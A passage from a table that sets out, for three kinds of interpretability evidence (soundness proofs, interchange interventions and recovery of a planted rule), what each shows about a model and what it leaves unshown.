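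| Proof of soundness | The model gives the rule's conclusion on every input in the stated range that meets its conditions | Conclusions the model reaches without the rule, and the model's steps |
| Interchange interventions | Changing part of the network affects the output as the algorithm requires, for the map and inputs in the test | Whether the model normally uses that part in this way, and whether other algorithms fit equally well |
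| Recovery of a planted rule | A method can find a rule that the researchers know the model follows | Whether the method works on ordinary models, and how the model carries out the rule |
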